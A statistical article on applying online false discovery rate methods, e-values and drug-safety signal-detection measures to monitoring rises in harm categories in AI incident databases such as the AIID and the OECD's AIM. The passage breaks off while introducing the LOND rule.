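# Online False Discovery Rate Control for Monitoring AI Incident Databases

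## Incident databases, false alarms and the false discovery rate

An AI incident database is a public record of events in which an AI system caused harm or came close to causing it. Researchers and regulators use these databases to look for trends, such as whether voice-cloning scams or robotaxi collisions have become more common. An analyst who checks many kinds of harm every month will regularly see jumps that are due to chance. Online false discovery rate control is a family of statistical methods that limit the expected share of false alarms among all the alarms the analyst raises, even when the tests continue with no fixed end.

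### The two databases

This kind of monitoring could use data from two large public sources, the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs AIM.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit whose executive director is Sean McGregor and whose lead editor is Daniel Atherton. Anyone may submit a document, usually a news article, but Atherton does most of the work. The database's *About* page credits Atherton with 902 new incidents and anonymous submitters, who are next on the list, with 156.

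The editors distinguish a report, which is one document, from an incident, which is the event that one or more reports describe. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) lists five questions for a new entry: whether there is a specific event, whether the editor can identify an AI system, whether that system helped to bring about the harm, whether there was actual harm or a credible near miss, and whether the evidence is adequate. Editors add a later article, lawsuit or regulator's notice about the same event to the existing incident as another report. In the data that Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) downloaded in March 2025 for *From Incidents to Insights*, incidents had between 1 and 58 reports each.

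Deciding where one incident ends and the next begins is partly a matter of judgement. The editors may record a coordinated disinformation campaign as a single incident, or record both the campaign and one of its episodes. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unsolved the question of whether repeats of the same failure should count once or many times. The answer matters to statisticians because these counts are the data they analyse.

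AIM relies on software for most of this. According to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the OECD's expert group on AI incidents develops it with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, and the pipeline introduced in November 2024 works as follows:

1. Event Registry, a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day, gathers articles about the same happening into an "event" and passes on the events that involve AI.
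2. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated news.
3. The models classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label.
4. Another model writes a title and summary and assigns the type of harm, the severity and the country, working from three articles.
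5. The software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

AIM collects articles on an event for four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event, so a long-running story can enter the database more than once.

Both collections are growing. Richards and colleagues counted 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the AIID in March 2025. Around 19 September 2026, its front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, showed incident number 1697 and report number 7977. These numbers slightly overstate the totals because editors retire duplicate entries. *AI Incident Roundup*, a quarterly review, reported 101 new incident numbers for August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025) and 148, or about 49 a month, for May to July 2026 (Atherton, 2026). AIM is much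 larger. The OECD listed more than 17,000 incidents and hazards in it in mid-September 2026. Its methodology page gives the daily intake as about 10 in one place and about 30 in another, so the monthly intake is somewhere between 300 and 900.

### How incidents get a harm category

An analyst who wants to know which harms are rising has to sort incidents into harm categories and count the incidents in each. The AIID hosts several classification schemes, but Sidhu and colleagues note that none covers the whole database. Sorting by hand is slow. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, found labels from one prominent harm taxonomy on only 214 of more than 750 incidents.

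Language models now do much of this work. The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses a model to classify AIID reports under five taxonomies, according to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). One taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains. Another rates each incident on 13 types of harm, and the counts overlap because a single incident can score on several. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* reports that the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two human experts agree with each other. It also says that some incidents will likely remain misclassified and advises readers to treat trends as indicative.

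The running example has 24 harm categories, the number of MIT subdomains, with 4 incidents expected in each category each month. That makes 96 incidents a month, roughly twice the AIID's intake in mid-2026 and well below AIM's. Real categories are far less even. In Atherton's own grouping of the 148 incidents from May to July 2026, scams and impersonation account for 27, while pricing, employment and profiling harms account for 5. More important than the exact numbers, the analyst must fix the categories before looking at the counts, because someone who notices a cluster and then defines a category around it will always find a "rise".

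### 288 tests a year

Each month the analyst tests each category for a rise in incidents. The null hypothesis is that incidents still enter the database at no more than the expected rate of 4 a month. This hypothesis concerns the recorded rate, which can rise because newspapers or editors pay more attention, even if the harm itself stays level.

The evidence comes as a p-value, a number that, if the null hypothesis is true, falls at or below any level *s* with probability at most *s*. At the customary level of 0.05, the analyst rejects the null hypothesis whenever the p-value is 0.05 or less. Each rejection is a flag, a declaration that the category's incidents have risen.

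Testing 24 categories every month for a year makes 288 tests. If nothing has changed and each test has its full 5% chance of a false flag, the analyst should expect 288 × 0.05 = 14.4 false flags a year, whether or not the tests are independent. The true figure is lower, because incidents come in whole numbers and a real test therefore usually has a somewhat smaller chance of error. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in the first month is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%. The analyst cannot tell these flags from real ones by their p-values alone.

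### Which errors to limit

The oldest remedy limits the family-wise error rate, the probability of raising even one false flag. The analyst can divide the 0.05 among the 288 tests and run each at about 0.00017, but this requires knowing the number of tests in advance, and a growing database has no fixed number. Javanmard and Montanari (2015), in *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate*, describe giving each new test a smaller level, so that the levels never add up to more than 0.05 however long the stream runs. Their example halves the level each time. In the running example, the 24th test, still in the first month, would then have a level of about three in a billion. Other schedules shrink the levels more slowly, but the levels must still approach zero, so late discoveries become very unlikely.

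Benjamini and Hochberg proposed a different target in 1995. Let *V* be the number of false flags so far and *D* the number of all flags. The false discovery proportion (FDP) is

FDP = *V* / max(*D*, 1),

so it is zero when there are no flags. With ten flags, two of them false, the FDP is 0.2. The analyst never sees this number, since nobody knows which flags are false. The false discovery rate (FDR) is its expected value, the average over many imagined repetitions of the same monitoring. The target in the running example is an FDR of 0.1.

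An FDR of 0.1 means that the proportion of false flags averages 0.1 over repeated use, so any given list may contain a higher proportion. For example, a method would have an FDR of 0.1 if it produced a list with no false flags nine times out of ten and a list of only false flags the tenth time. When no category has changed, every flag is false and the FDP is either 0 or 1, so the FDR equals the probability of raising any flag, which is also the family-wise error rate. When some rises are real, the FDR can be lower than the family-wise error rate, because a list with many true flags can include a few false ones and still have a low FDP.

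That tradeoff is acceptable if a flag prompts a researcher to read the underlying reports, because one wasted reading in ten does little harm. But the family-wise error rate is probably the better target when a flag leads directly to a public accusation or a product recall.

### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

Benjamini and Hochberg also gave a procedure, usually shortened to BH, that keeps the FDR at or below a chosen level α when the analyst has all the p-values in hand. Javanmard and Montanari set it out in two steps:

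1. Sort the *n* p-values from smallest to largest. Find the largest rank *i* at which the *i*th smallest p-value is no greater than α*i*/*n*.
2. Flag every hypothesis whose p-value is no greater than the one at that rank. If no rank qualifies, flag nothing.

Here are five invented p-values, with α = 0.1:

| Harm category | p-value | Rank | Limit (0.1 × rank / 5) | Within limit? | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
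| Scams and impersonation | 0.004 | 1 | 0.02 | Yes | Yes |
| Errors in legal filings | 0.045 | 2 | 0.04 | No | Yes |
| Automated driving | 0.055 | 3 | 0.06 | Yes | Yes |
| Sexual deepfakes | 0.30 | 4 | 0.08 | No | No |
| Pricing and employment | 0.70 | 5 | 0.10 | No | No |

The largest rank whose p-value is within its limit is 3, so BH flags the first three categories. It flags legal filings even though that category's p-value exceeds its own limit, because the third category's p-value is within its limit. The limits also loosen as small p-values accumulate, so a category that BH would not flag in a quiet month can be flagged in a month when many others have risen.

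### How the tests depend on one another

The BH guarantee rests on an assumption about how the p-values relate to one another. Three such assumptions recur in the literature.

BH's guarantee holds when the p-values are independent, meaning that one category's p-value carries no information about the others. Delivery-robot collisions in Chicago and fabricated citations in Indian court filings come close to this, at least in how the events themselves occur.

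Positive regression dependence on a subset (PRDS) allows the p-values to rise and fall together. A set of p-value lists is "increasing" if raising any p-value in a list never removes that list from the set. PRDS holds if, for every category whose null hypothesis is true and every increasing set, the probability that the full list lies in the set never falls as that category's p-value rises. Roughly, a high p-value in an unchanged category never makes high p-values elsewhere less likely. A general surge of press interest in AI could produce this pattern by raising the counts for scams, deepfakes and chatbot harms in the same month. BH keeps its guarantee under PRDS too.

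Arbitrary dependence means making no assumption about how the tests relate. This suits incident data, because a rise in one category's count can come with a fall in another's. Atherton describes how reports of manipulated media around an election in Kosovo led to a deliberate search through older local coverage, which produced a cluster of new entries. Editors have limited hours, so a long search on one subject may well mean fewer entries on others that month. Classification errors can have the same effect. When a model labels a fraud case as misinformation, the misinformation count goes up and the fraud count goes down. In both cases a low p-value in one category goes with higher ones elsewhere, which violates PRDS. Under arbitrary dependence, BH has no general guarantee of controlling the false discovery rate at its stated level.

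Even a method that allows arbitrary dependence between tests requires each p-value to be valid by itself. Duplicate or clustered incidents within a single category can make that category's p-value invalid.

### Why a growing database needs an online rule

BH needs the complete list of p-values, but an incident database keeps adding new ones. Rerunning BH on the longer list each month can reverse earlier flags. Suppose five unremarkable p-values (0.35, 0.48, 0.61, 0.82 and 0.90) join the five in the table. With ten tests, the limits for the three smallest p-values fall by half, to 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. Scams, at 0.004, keeps its flag. Legal filings and automated driving lose theirs, because their p-values now exceed their limits and no larger p-value falls within its own. An analyst who had already alerted a regulator about either one would have to withdraw the alert because of unremarkable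 data on other subjects, even though the evidence behind the alert had not changed.

Another option is to run BH separately on each month's 24 p-values and keep all earlier decisions. The limit of 0.1 then applies to each month, not to the accumulated list. If nothing has changed in any category, each month has up to a 10% chance of producing at least one flag. If the months are also independent, the chance of at least one flag over a year is up to 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. All of those flags would be false, so the FDR of the year's list could reach about 0.72, against a target of 0.1.

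An online procedure decides on each hypothesis as it arrives, without knowing the later ones or how many there will be. In Javanmard and Montanari's formulation, the analyst sets the level for the next test using only the decisions on earlier tests, flags the hypothesis if its p-value is at or below that level, and does not revisit the decision. Dean Foster and Robert Stine had introduced this setting earlier, with a rule that controls a related quantity, the expected number of false flags divided by the expected number of flags. Javanmard and Montanari believed their rules were the first to control the FDR itself in this setting. Later researchers built similar rules on e-values, an alternative measure of evidence that makes arbitrary dependence easier to handle.

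There appears to be no published application of online FDR control to an AI incident database, though a small one could easily have gone unnoticed. The nearest effort is a framework that uses techniques from disease surveillance to interpret noisy media reports. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that Simon Mylius, an affiliate researcher at MIT FutureTech, is working on it with the AIID and Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce. Disease surveillance is a close parallel because health agencies also watch many case counts at once for outbreaks. It is not yet clear whether the framework will limit false alarms across categories.

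## Turning incident counts into tests

Online procedures need one p-value or e-value for each hypothesis. To calculate it, the analyst counts the incidents in a category, estimates how many to expect if nothing has changed, and compares the two. Estimating the expected count takes the most judgement, because "nothing has changed" can mean several things.

### From a list to a count

The analyst counts incidents rather than reports, and dates each one by when it entered the database or when it happened. Monthly counts by entry date stay fixed, but they can jump after a search through old coverage, as happened with the Kosovo election entries. Counts by event date avoid such jumps, but recent months stay incomplete until editors catch up. The running example uses the entry date, which fits the definition of the recorded rate.

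The classification method also has to stay the same. If one version of a language model sorted last year's incidents and a newer version sorts this month's, a count can rise only because the model changed. Running the newer model over the whole history removes this problem.

### Three null hypotheses

Suppose that a category with 4 expected incidents receives 11 this month. The simplest null hypothesis is that its recorded rate has not risen above 4 a month. If incidents arrive independently of one another, the monthly count follows a Poisson distribution. With a mean of μ, the probability of exactly *x* incidents is

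e^(−μ) μ^x / x!

The p-value is the probability of 11 or more incidents when μ is 4, which is about 0.0028. The true probability would be higher if incidents came in clusters. Lower rates need no separate test, because 11 or more incidents would be even less likely if μ were below 4.

Eight incidents give a p-value of 0.051 and nine give 0.021. A test at the 0.05 level therefore flags counts of nine or more, with a 2.1% chance of a false flag. If nothing had changed, the 288 tests in a year would produce about 6 false flags, fewer than the maximum of 14.4 expected at the 0.05 level.

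An analyst might instead test whether the category's share of all incidents has risen. In the running example, its normal share is 4 out of 96, or 1 in 24. If that share hasn't changed, the category's count, given the month's total, follows a binomial distribution in which each incident has a 1 in 24 chance of belonging to the category. If the total is the usual 96, 11 incidents give a p-value of 0.0022. But if press interest has doubled the total to 192, the expected count is 8 and the same 11 incidents give a p-value of 0.18.

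The share test removes growth that affects every category equally. But when each incident has a single category, the shares must add up to one, so a surge in deepfakes lowers every other share and can hide a real rise in scams. A fall in deepfakes can likewise make scams appear to rise. This constraint also makes the tests negatively dependent, so the PRDS assumption is hard to defend.

The remaining null hypothesis is that incidents per unit of use have not risen. The analyst scales the expected count in proportion to use, so if use of the relevant systems grows by 50%, the expected count rises from 4 to 6. Eleven incidents then have a p-value of 0.043. Drug-safety researchers use a null of this kind. In *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (2015), the expected number of adverse events is a known function of the population at risk. For AI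 systems, trustworthy figures for use are hard to find.

The table applies all three tests to the same month, with 11 incidents in the category, 192 in total and use up by half.

| Null hypothesis | Expected count | p-value | What a flag means |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recorded rate has not risen | 4 | 0.0028 | More of these incidents are entering the database |
| The share of all incidents has not risen | 8 | 0.18 | The category has grown relative to the others |
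| Incidents per unit of use have not risen | 6 | 0.043 | Recorded incidents have grown faster than use |

Even the last of these does not quite test the harm rate, because the proportion of harmful events that reach the database may have changed. Testing the recorded rate needs no outside data, so it is probably the most practical choice for a public database, provided that the analyst describes a flag only as a rise in records. The analyst must choose the test before seeing the counts, because the smallest p-value from all three tests is not a valid p-value.

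### An e-value from the same count

*Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) defines an e-value as a nonnegative number whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis. Large values are evidence against the null. An e-value can be thought of as the payout on a $1 bet that makes no profit on average if the null is true.

The standard way to build one is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the data under a chosen alternative divided by their probability under the null. If the alternative is that the rate has doubled from 4 to 8, the ratio for *x* incidents is

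[e^(−8) 8^x / x!] / [e^(−4) 4^x / x!] = 2^x e^(−4).

For 11 incidents this is 2,048 × 0.0183, or about 37.5. To check that it is an e-value, multiply the ratio for each possible count by that count's probability under the null, then add up the results:

Σ [e^(−4) 4^x / x!] × 2^x e^(−4) = e^(−8) Σ 8^x / x! = e^(−8) × e^8 = 1.

The null probabilities cancel and leave the probabilities under the alternative, which sum to 1. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) gives this as a general lemma for likelihood ratios between two fully specified hypotheses. If the true rate μ is below 4, the expected value is e^(μ−4), which is less than 1, so the e-value is also valid for lower rates.

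Five incidents give an e-value of 0.59 and six give 1.2, so the evidence begins to favour a doubled rate at six. Eight incidents, the average under a doubled rate, give only 4.7. The verbal scale in *Confidence and discoveries with e-values* (2019) labels values between about 3.2 and 10 "substantial" evidence, but 4.7 is too weak to justify flagging a category when an analyst runs 24 tests a month.

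Xu and Ramdas (2023) point out in *Online multiple testing with e-values* that the inverse of an e-value is always a valid p-value. This follows from Markov's inequality, by which a nonnegative quantity with a mean of at most 1 has at most a 1/20 chance of reaching 20. In the example, the inverse is 1/37.5, or about 0.027, nearly ten times the Poisson p-value of 0.0028. At the 0.05 level, the e-value test requires 11 incidents, compared with 9 for the Poisson test.

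In return, e-values are easier to combine. Ramdas and Wang note that the average of several e-values for the same null is also an e-value, however they depend on one another, and that p-values lack this property. They also show that the loss of power comes from the choice of e-value, not from e-values as such. An analyst could use an "all-or-nothing" e-value that equals 46.8 for nine or more incidents and zero otherwise. Its null expectation is 46.8 × 0.0214, which is 1, and it flags at nine incidents, just as the Poisson test does. But it is zero for eight incidents, as it is for none, and multiplying that zero by later evidence always gives zero, whereas the likelihood ratio still counts eight incidents as some evidence against the null.

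### Why the alternative comes first

The choice of a doubled rate was arbitrary. With 11 incidents, an alternative of 1.5 times the old rate gives an e-value of 11.7, and a tripled rate gives 59.4. The e-value is largest, about 62.0, when the alternative equals the observed count, which is 2.75 times the old rate.

An analyst who picks the alternative this way every month no longer has an e-value. For any count above 4, the fitted ratio is (x/4)^x e^(4−x). Multiplying by the null probability and simplifying leaves

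x^x e^(−x) / x!,

which is the probability that a Poisson variable with mean *x* comes out at exactly *x*. This is roughly 1/√(2πx), and it shrinks so slowly that the sum over all counts is infinite. The expected value under the null is therefore infinite, where an e-value allows at most 1. Researchers in model selection have met the same sum. *Higher-order asymptotics for the parametric complexity* (2015) uses a sum of maximised likelihoods to define a model's "parametric complexity", and *An Empirical Study of MDL Model Selection with Infinite Parametric Complexity* gives the Poisson model as a case where it is infinite.

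The analyst can still use the fitted ratio as a test statistic. Its inverse, 1/62.0 or 0.016, is a valid p-value here because it equals the Chernoff bound, a standard upper bound on the Poisson tail probability. Drug-safety statisticians use the same ratio and simulate data under the null to get a p-value, as Huang and Chakraborty (2026) describe in *A Nonparametric Bayesian Local-Global Model for Enhanced Adverse Event Signal Detection*. However, the analyst cannot put 62.0 into a procedure whose guarantee requires the statistic's expected value under the null to be at most 1.

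The analyst can hedge without invalidating the test by choosing several alternatives before the month begins and averaging their e-values. Equal weights on 1.5-fold, 2-fold and 3-fold rises give (11.7 + 37.5 + 59.4)/3, or about 36.2. This is slightly less than the 2-fold value alone, but it gives some protection if the real rise is smaller or larger.

### When the baseline is an estimate

The baseline of 4 incidents a month, treated as known so far, is in practice estimated from the category's own past, for example from 48 incidents over the previous 12 months, and that count is partly luck. If the true rate were 5 a month, a year would bring 60 incidents on average, but roughly one year in fifteen would bring 48 or fewer. An analyst who then used 4 as the baseline would be testing against a false null hypothesis even though the category's rate had not changed.

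At a true rate of 5, the probability of 11 or more incidents is 0.014, about five times the reported 0.0028. The e-value then has an expected value of e^(5−4), or 2.7, when it should be at most 1. The error repeats every month until the analyst updates the baseline, and no correction for multiple testing fixes it.

A conditional test avoids the problem by comparing this month directly with the past. There are 11 incidents this month and 48 in the previous 12 months, 59 in all. If the rate has been the same throughout, each of the 59 had a 1 in 13 chance of falling in this month, whatever that rate was. The p-value is the probability of 11 or more successes in 59 trials with a success chance of 1/13, which is 0.0049. With only three past months and 12 past incidents, the same monthly average of 4, the p-value would be 0.015. Both p-values are larger than 0.0028 because the test accounts for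 not knowing the baseline.

Hao, Grünwald and colleagues (2023), in *E-values for k-Sample Tests With Exponential Families*, construct the corresponding e-value. They condition on the total count, which reduces the null to a single known distribution, and take the likelihood ratio there. If the rate doubled this month, each incident's chance of falling in it would be 2/14, or 1/7, compared with 1/13 under the null. The e-value is

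(13/7)^11 × (13/14)^48 ≈ 25.8,

compared with 37.5 for a known baseline. Hao and colleagues prove that for Poisson counts no other e-value for this null has a higher expected logarithm under the chosen alternative, and *Optimal E-Values for Exponential Families* (2024) reaches the same result by a different route. The expected logarithm matters because it sets how fast evidence grows when the analyst multiplies e-values from successive months.

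The conditional test assumes a steady rate over the past year, but the AIID's quarterly intake rose by almost half in the nine months to mid-2026. If every category grew at that pace, one that averaged 4 incidents a month over the past year would now receive about 5.2, and the test would flag too often. The analyst could fit a trend, which adds another estimate with its own error, or switch to the share null, which is unaffected by growth common to all categories. Comparing 11 of this month's 96 incidents with 48 of the past year's 1,152 by Fisher's exact test, which conditions on all row and column totals, gives a p-value of 0.0039.

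If the mix of countries or news sources has changed, the analyst can compare shares within each group and combine the results. *Safe Sequential Testing and Effect Estimation in Stratified Count Data* (2023) gives e-values for this, a counterpart to a test epidemiologists have long used for grouped tables.

A rolling baseline also gradually absorbs a lasting increase. Suppose a category rises from 4 to 8 incidents a month and stays there. Each high month enters the next month's baseline, and after a year the baseline is 8. The test then no longer detects an increase, even though the category still receives twice as many incidents as it once did. Keeping the baseline period fixed prevents this, but as the period ages, it becomes less representative of how editors work now.

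### Measures from drug safety

Drug regulators have worked with similar data for decades. They collect reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and companies. The United States collection held more than 29 million reports by 2024, according to Huang and Chakraborty. Regulators usually do not know how many people took a drug without harm, so analysts cannot calculate a rate per user. Instead, they compare each drug with the rest of the database, which they call disproportionality analysis.

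The method carries over by putting AI systems in place of drugs and harms in place of side effects. This invented table covers a year of the running example:

| | Scams | Other harms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice generators | 11 | 85 | 96 |
| All other AI systems | 37 | 1,019 | 1,056 |
| Total | 48 | 1,104 | 1,152 |

If system type and harm type were independent, the expected count in the first cell would be 96 × 48 / 1,152 = 4. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual measures and the thresholds at which analysts declare a signal.

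| Measure | Calculation | Result | Usual threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional reporting ratio | (11/96) / (37/1,056) | 3.27 | At least 2, with a chi-square of at least 4 and 3 or more reports |
| Reporting odds ratio | (11 × 1,019) / (85 × 37) | 3.56 | 95% interval entirely above 1, with 3 or more reports |
| Information component | log₂(11/4) | 1.46 | 95% interval entirely above 0 |

The proportional reporting ratio compares the share of scams among voice-generator incidents with their share among all other incidents. The chi-square statistic is 12.0, so the pair passes. It also passes on the odds ratio, whose interval runs from 1.75 to 7.24. Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty (2026), in *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining*, calculate the proportional reporting ratio from the columns instead of the rows, which gives 2.98 for this table. The odds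 ratio is the same whether it is calculated from the rows or the columns.

A signal here means that voice generators and scams occur together more often than the totals predict, not that scams are rising or that voice generators are riskier per use. Cutroneo and colleagues warn repeatedly against reading these ratios as risks, and they note that the measures are interdependent. In what drug researchers call masking, adding 100 scams by other AI systems to the table lowers the odds ratio for voice generators from 3.56 to 0.96, although the 11 incidents are still there.

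Small counts can also produce extreme ratios. In an example from Tan and colleagues, a pair with one report and an expected count of 0.01 has a ratio of 100. Bayesian methods pull such estimates towards a typical value, which is called shrinkage. With the simple prior distribution that Tan and colleagues use, the estimate becomes (1 + 0.5)/(0.01 + 0.5), or 2.94. The same prior lowers the ratio for 11 reports against an expected 4 only from 2.75 to 2.56, because a larger count carries more information. The Gamma-Poisson Shrinker, a widely used method, estimates its prior from the whole table.

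None of these thresholds fixes an FDR, and a database with thousands of drugs and side effects produces many chance signals. Ahmed, Dalmasso and colleagues (2010), in *False Discovery Rate Estimation for Frequentist Pharmacovigilance Signal Detection Methods*, developed FDR estimates to replace fixed cutoffs. Ahmed and Poncet, in *RFET*, document a software version based on Fisher's exact test, with an FDR threshold as the default. It can also use "mid-p-values", which count only half the probability of the observed result, but these don't suit an analyst who needs a strict guarantee. For 11 incidents when 4 were expected, the mid-p-value is 0.0019, but the probability of getting a value that low under the null is 0.0028.

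Bayesian versions calculate the probability that a pair has no real association, given the data. The average of this probability over the flagged pairs estimates the FDR of the list, and the analyst can adjust the threshold until the estimate is low enough. Huang and Chakraborty combine an FDR-controlling rule with a model that shares information between similar drugs. In their simulations, their method often found at least twice as many of the true signals as existing methods when signals were weak and side effects rare. This approach could suit AI incidents, where most systems have few entries, but the accuracy of the estimated FDR depends on the model.

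Drug-safety studies vary in how they handle multiple testing. Cavadino and colleagues (2018) describe a European network that applies an FDR procedure to thousands of combinations of medicines and birth defects. *Neurological adverse events of ROS1 inhibitors for non-small cell lung cancer* applies Benjamini-Hochberg, while *Cardiac arrhythmias associated with S1PRMs* makes no formal correction and instead requires four measures to agree. Requiring agreement does not limit the FDR, and it is a weaker check than it would be with independent measures, because all four come from the same table. Cutroneo and colleagues cite a review of 92 drug-safety studies, most of which did not deal adequately with multiple testing.

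These corrections also need a complete table, so rerunning them on a growing database can reverse earlier flags, as with Benjamini-Hochberg.

### Harms too new to have a category

Every test above needs a category that existed before the data arrived. New kinds of harm, which are often the ones analysts most want to catch, don't have one. Suppose an editor notices three incidents in a month in which AI agents deleted company records, and creates a category for them. The category has no past count, and setting the expected count to zero would make a single incident infinitely strong evidence. A language model can apply the new label to old incidents, but it will miss events that editors never entered because nobody was looking for them.

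Choosing a label after seeing the incidents also causes false alarms. Suppose the 96 monthly incidents fall at random into 960 narrow types, each with an expected count of 0.1. The probability that a given type has three or more incidents in a month is about 0.00015, so such a cluster looks like overwhelming evidence of a change. But the chance that at least one of the 960 types reaches three is about 14% in a month and 83% over a year. An editor who waits for a cluster and then names it will usually find one within the year even if nothing has changed. The p-value of 0.00015 would be correct only if the editor had picked that type in advance, and the editor could not list all the other types they might have noticed.

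The remedy is to define the category from the first incidents and test it only on later ones. The editor writes down the definition, leaves out the three incidents that prompted it and starts counting from the next entry. If there is no reliable history, the null can be a rate chosen for practical reasons, such as one incident a month. If four arrive in the first full month, the p-value is 0.019. A flag is then evidence that the category receives more than one incident a month, which may be reason enough to investigate, but not that the rate has risen.

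An analyst can also watch for unforeseen harms by keeping a residual category for incidents that fit nowhere else. Past counts in this category provide a baseline, so the analyst can test it like the others. If a test flags the category, the analyst will still need to read its incidents to identify the new harm.

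## The Benjamini-Yekutieli correction and online rules for p-values

The Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure is not guaranteed to control the false discovery rate at the chosen level when the analyst does not know how the month's 24 p-values depend on one another. But dependence can raise its false discovery rate by at most a known factor. The Benjamini-Yekutieli correction divides the level by that factor, which makes the procedure valid under any dependence. The same correction works for LOND, one of the online rules, but the other online rules need stronger assumptions.

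### How far dependence can inflate the error of BH

If an analyst runs BH at level α on *m* categories and it flags *R* of them, every flagged category has a p-value of at most α*R*/*m*.

We can divide the interval from 0 to α into *m* bands of width α/*m*. With 24 categories and α = 0.1, each band is about 0.0042 wide. A p-value in the *k*th band is above α(*k*−1)/*m*, so BH can flag it only when the total number of flagged categories, *R*, is at least *k*. If that flag is false, it adds 1/*R*, which is at most 1/*k*, to the false discovery proportion.

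If a category has not changed and its p-value is uniform, the p-value falls in any given band with probability α/*m*. On average, the category therefore adds at most

(α/m) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m) = αℓ_m / m

to the FDR, where ℓ_m is the *m*th harmonic number. There are at most *m* unchanged categories, so the FDR is at most αℓ_m. The bound also holds for conservative p-values, which tend to fall in higher bands or above α altogether. For 24 categories ℓ is about 3.78, so BH at 0.1 could have an FDR of up to 0.378.

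An artificial example reaches this limit. Suppose no category has changed and, for each *k* from 1 to 24, there is a probability of 0.1/*k* that exactly *k* randomly chosen categories get p-values in the *k*th band while the rest get p-values above 0.1. A given category then lands in the *k*th band with probability (0.1/*k*) × (*k*/24) = 0.1/24, so each p-value is valid by itself. But BH flags all *k* chosen categories every time. The chance of at least one flag is 0.1 × 3.78, or 0.378, and every flag is false. If the p-values were independent, that chance would be 0.1.

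Real incident data are unlikely to follow such a contrived pattern. In the simulations in *Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research* (Robertson and Wason, 2018), BH kept the false discovery rate below its target of 0.05 even with a mixture of positive and negative correlations. However, an analyst with a few dozen months of data cannot rule out harmful forms of dependence.

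The Benjamini-Yekutieli (BY) correction, published in 2001, runs BH at level α/ℓ_m, which reduces the bound from αℓ_m to α. In the running example, the level drops from 0.1 to 0.0265, and the threshold for a single flag drops from 0.0042 to 0.0011. If one category receives 11 incidents, with a p-value of 0.0028, and the others are unremarkable, BH flags that category but BY does not.

BY is even stricter here than the Bonferroni correction, which tests each category at α/*m* and also allows any dependence. Bonferroni's threshold is 0.0042, so it flags the category too. BY's thresholds rise by 0.0011 with each rank and exceed Bonferroni's only from the fourth rank on, so BY has an advantage only in months when it flags at least four categories. If an analyst expects one or two rises a month, Bonferroni is the better choice for a single month's list.

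### Reshaping functions

BY is one member of a larger family that Blanchard and Roquain described in 2008. They replace the rank *k* in BH's threshold with a reshaping function β(*k*), so that the threshold becomes αβ(*k*)/*m*. Xu and Ramdas give the general form:

β(r) = ∫₀^r x dν(x),

where ν is any probability distribution on the nonnegative numbers. When ν puts its weight only on whole numbers, β(*r*) is the sum of *k*ν(*k*) for *k* up to *r*.

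The band argument shows why every choice of ν works. The *k*th band now has width α*k*ν(*k*)/*m*, and a false flag in it still adds at most 1/*k* to the false discovery proportion. Their product is αν(*k*)/*m*. Since the weights ν(*k*) sum to 1, each unchanged category adds at most α/*m* to the false discovery rate.

BY corresponds to ν(*k*) = 1/(*k*ℓ_m), which makes β(*r*) = *r*/ℓ_m. Putting all the weight on 1 makes β equal to 1 for any number of flags, which gives the Bonferroni correction. If the analyst instead puts half the weight on 1 and half on 6, the threshold is 0.0021 for one to five flags and 0.0146 for six or more. BY's thresholds are 0.0011 for one flag and 0.0066 for six, so this choice is more lenient than BY there but stricter for two to five. In effect, ν is a guess at how many flags there will be, and the analyst has to make it before seeing the p-values.

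### Alpha-investing

BY, like BH, needs the complete list of p-values, but online rules do not. Most online rules treat the permitted error as a budget. Each test uses some of it, and each flag adds some back because it increases the denominator of the false discovery proportion, which leaves room for more false flags later.

Javanmard and Montanari describe the accounting in Foster and Stine's alpha-investing rule. The analyst starts with a budget of at most α and chooses a level α_t for each test. A test that produces no flag reduces the budget by α_t/(1 − α_t), and a flag increases it by α. With α = 0.1 and α_t = 0.02, a test with no flag subtracts 0.0204 and a flag adds 0.1. The analyst may choose the levels freely as long as the budget could never become negative.

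The original proof covers the marginal FDR (mFDR), which is the ratio of expected false flags to expected flags, with a constant such as 1 added to the denominator. It requires that the probability of flagging an unchanged category be at most α_t, given all earlier decisions.

The mFDR and the FDR can be very different when tests are dependent. Javanmard and Montanari simulated 1,000 test statistics with correlations of plus or minus 0.5 and applied BY at 0.05. The FDR stayed below 0.05, but the mFDR reached 0.45. They also found that early success could end testing under alpha-investing. In streams with many true effects, the budget grew so fast that the levels approached 1, where a single unsuccessful test could use up the budget. At a level of 0.9, such a test reduces the budget by 9.

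### LOND and its reshaped version

LOND stands for "levels based on number of discoveries". The analyst fixes weights γ_1, γ_2, … that sum to at most 1 and tests hypothesis *t* at

α_t = αγ_t (|R_{t−1}| + 1),

where |R_{t−1}| is the number of flags before test *t*. A flag therefore raises every later level, by αγ_t at test *t*.

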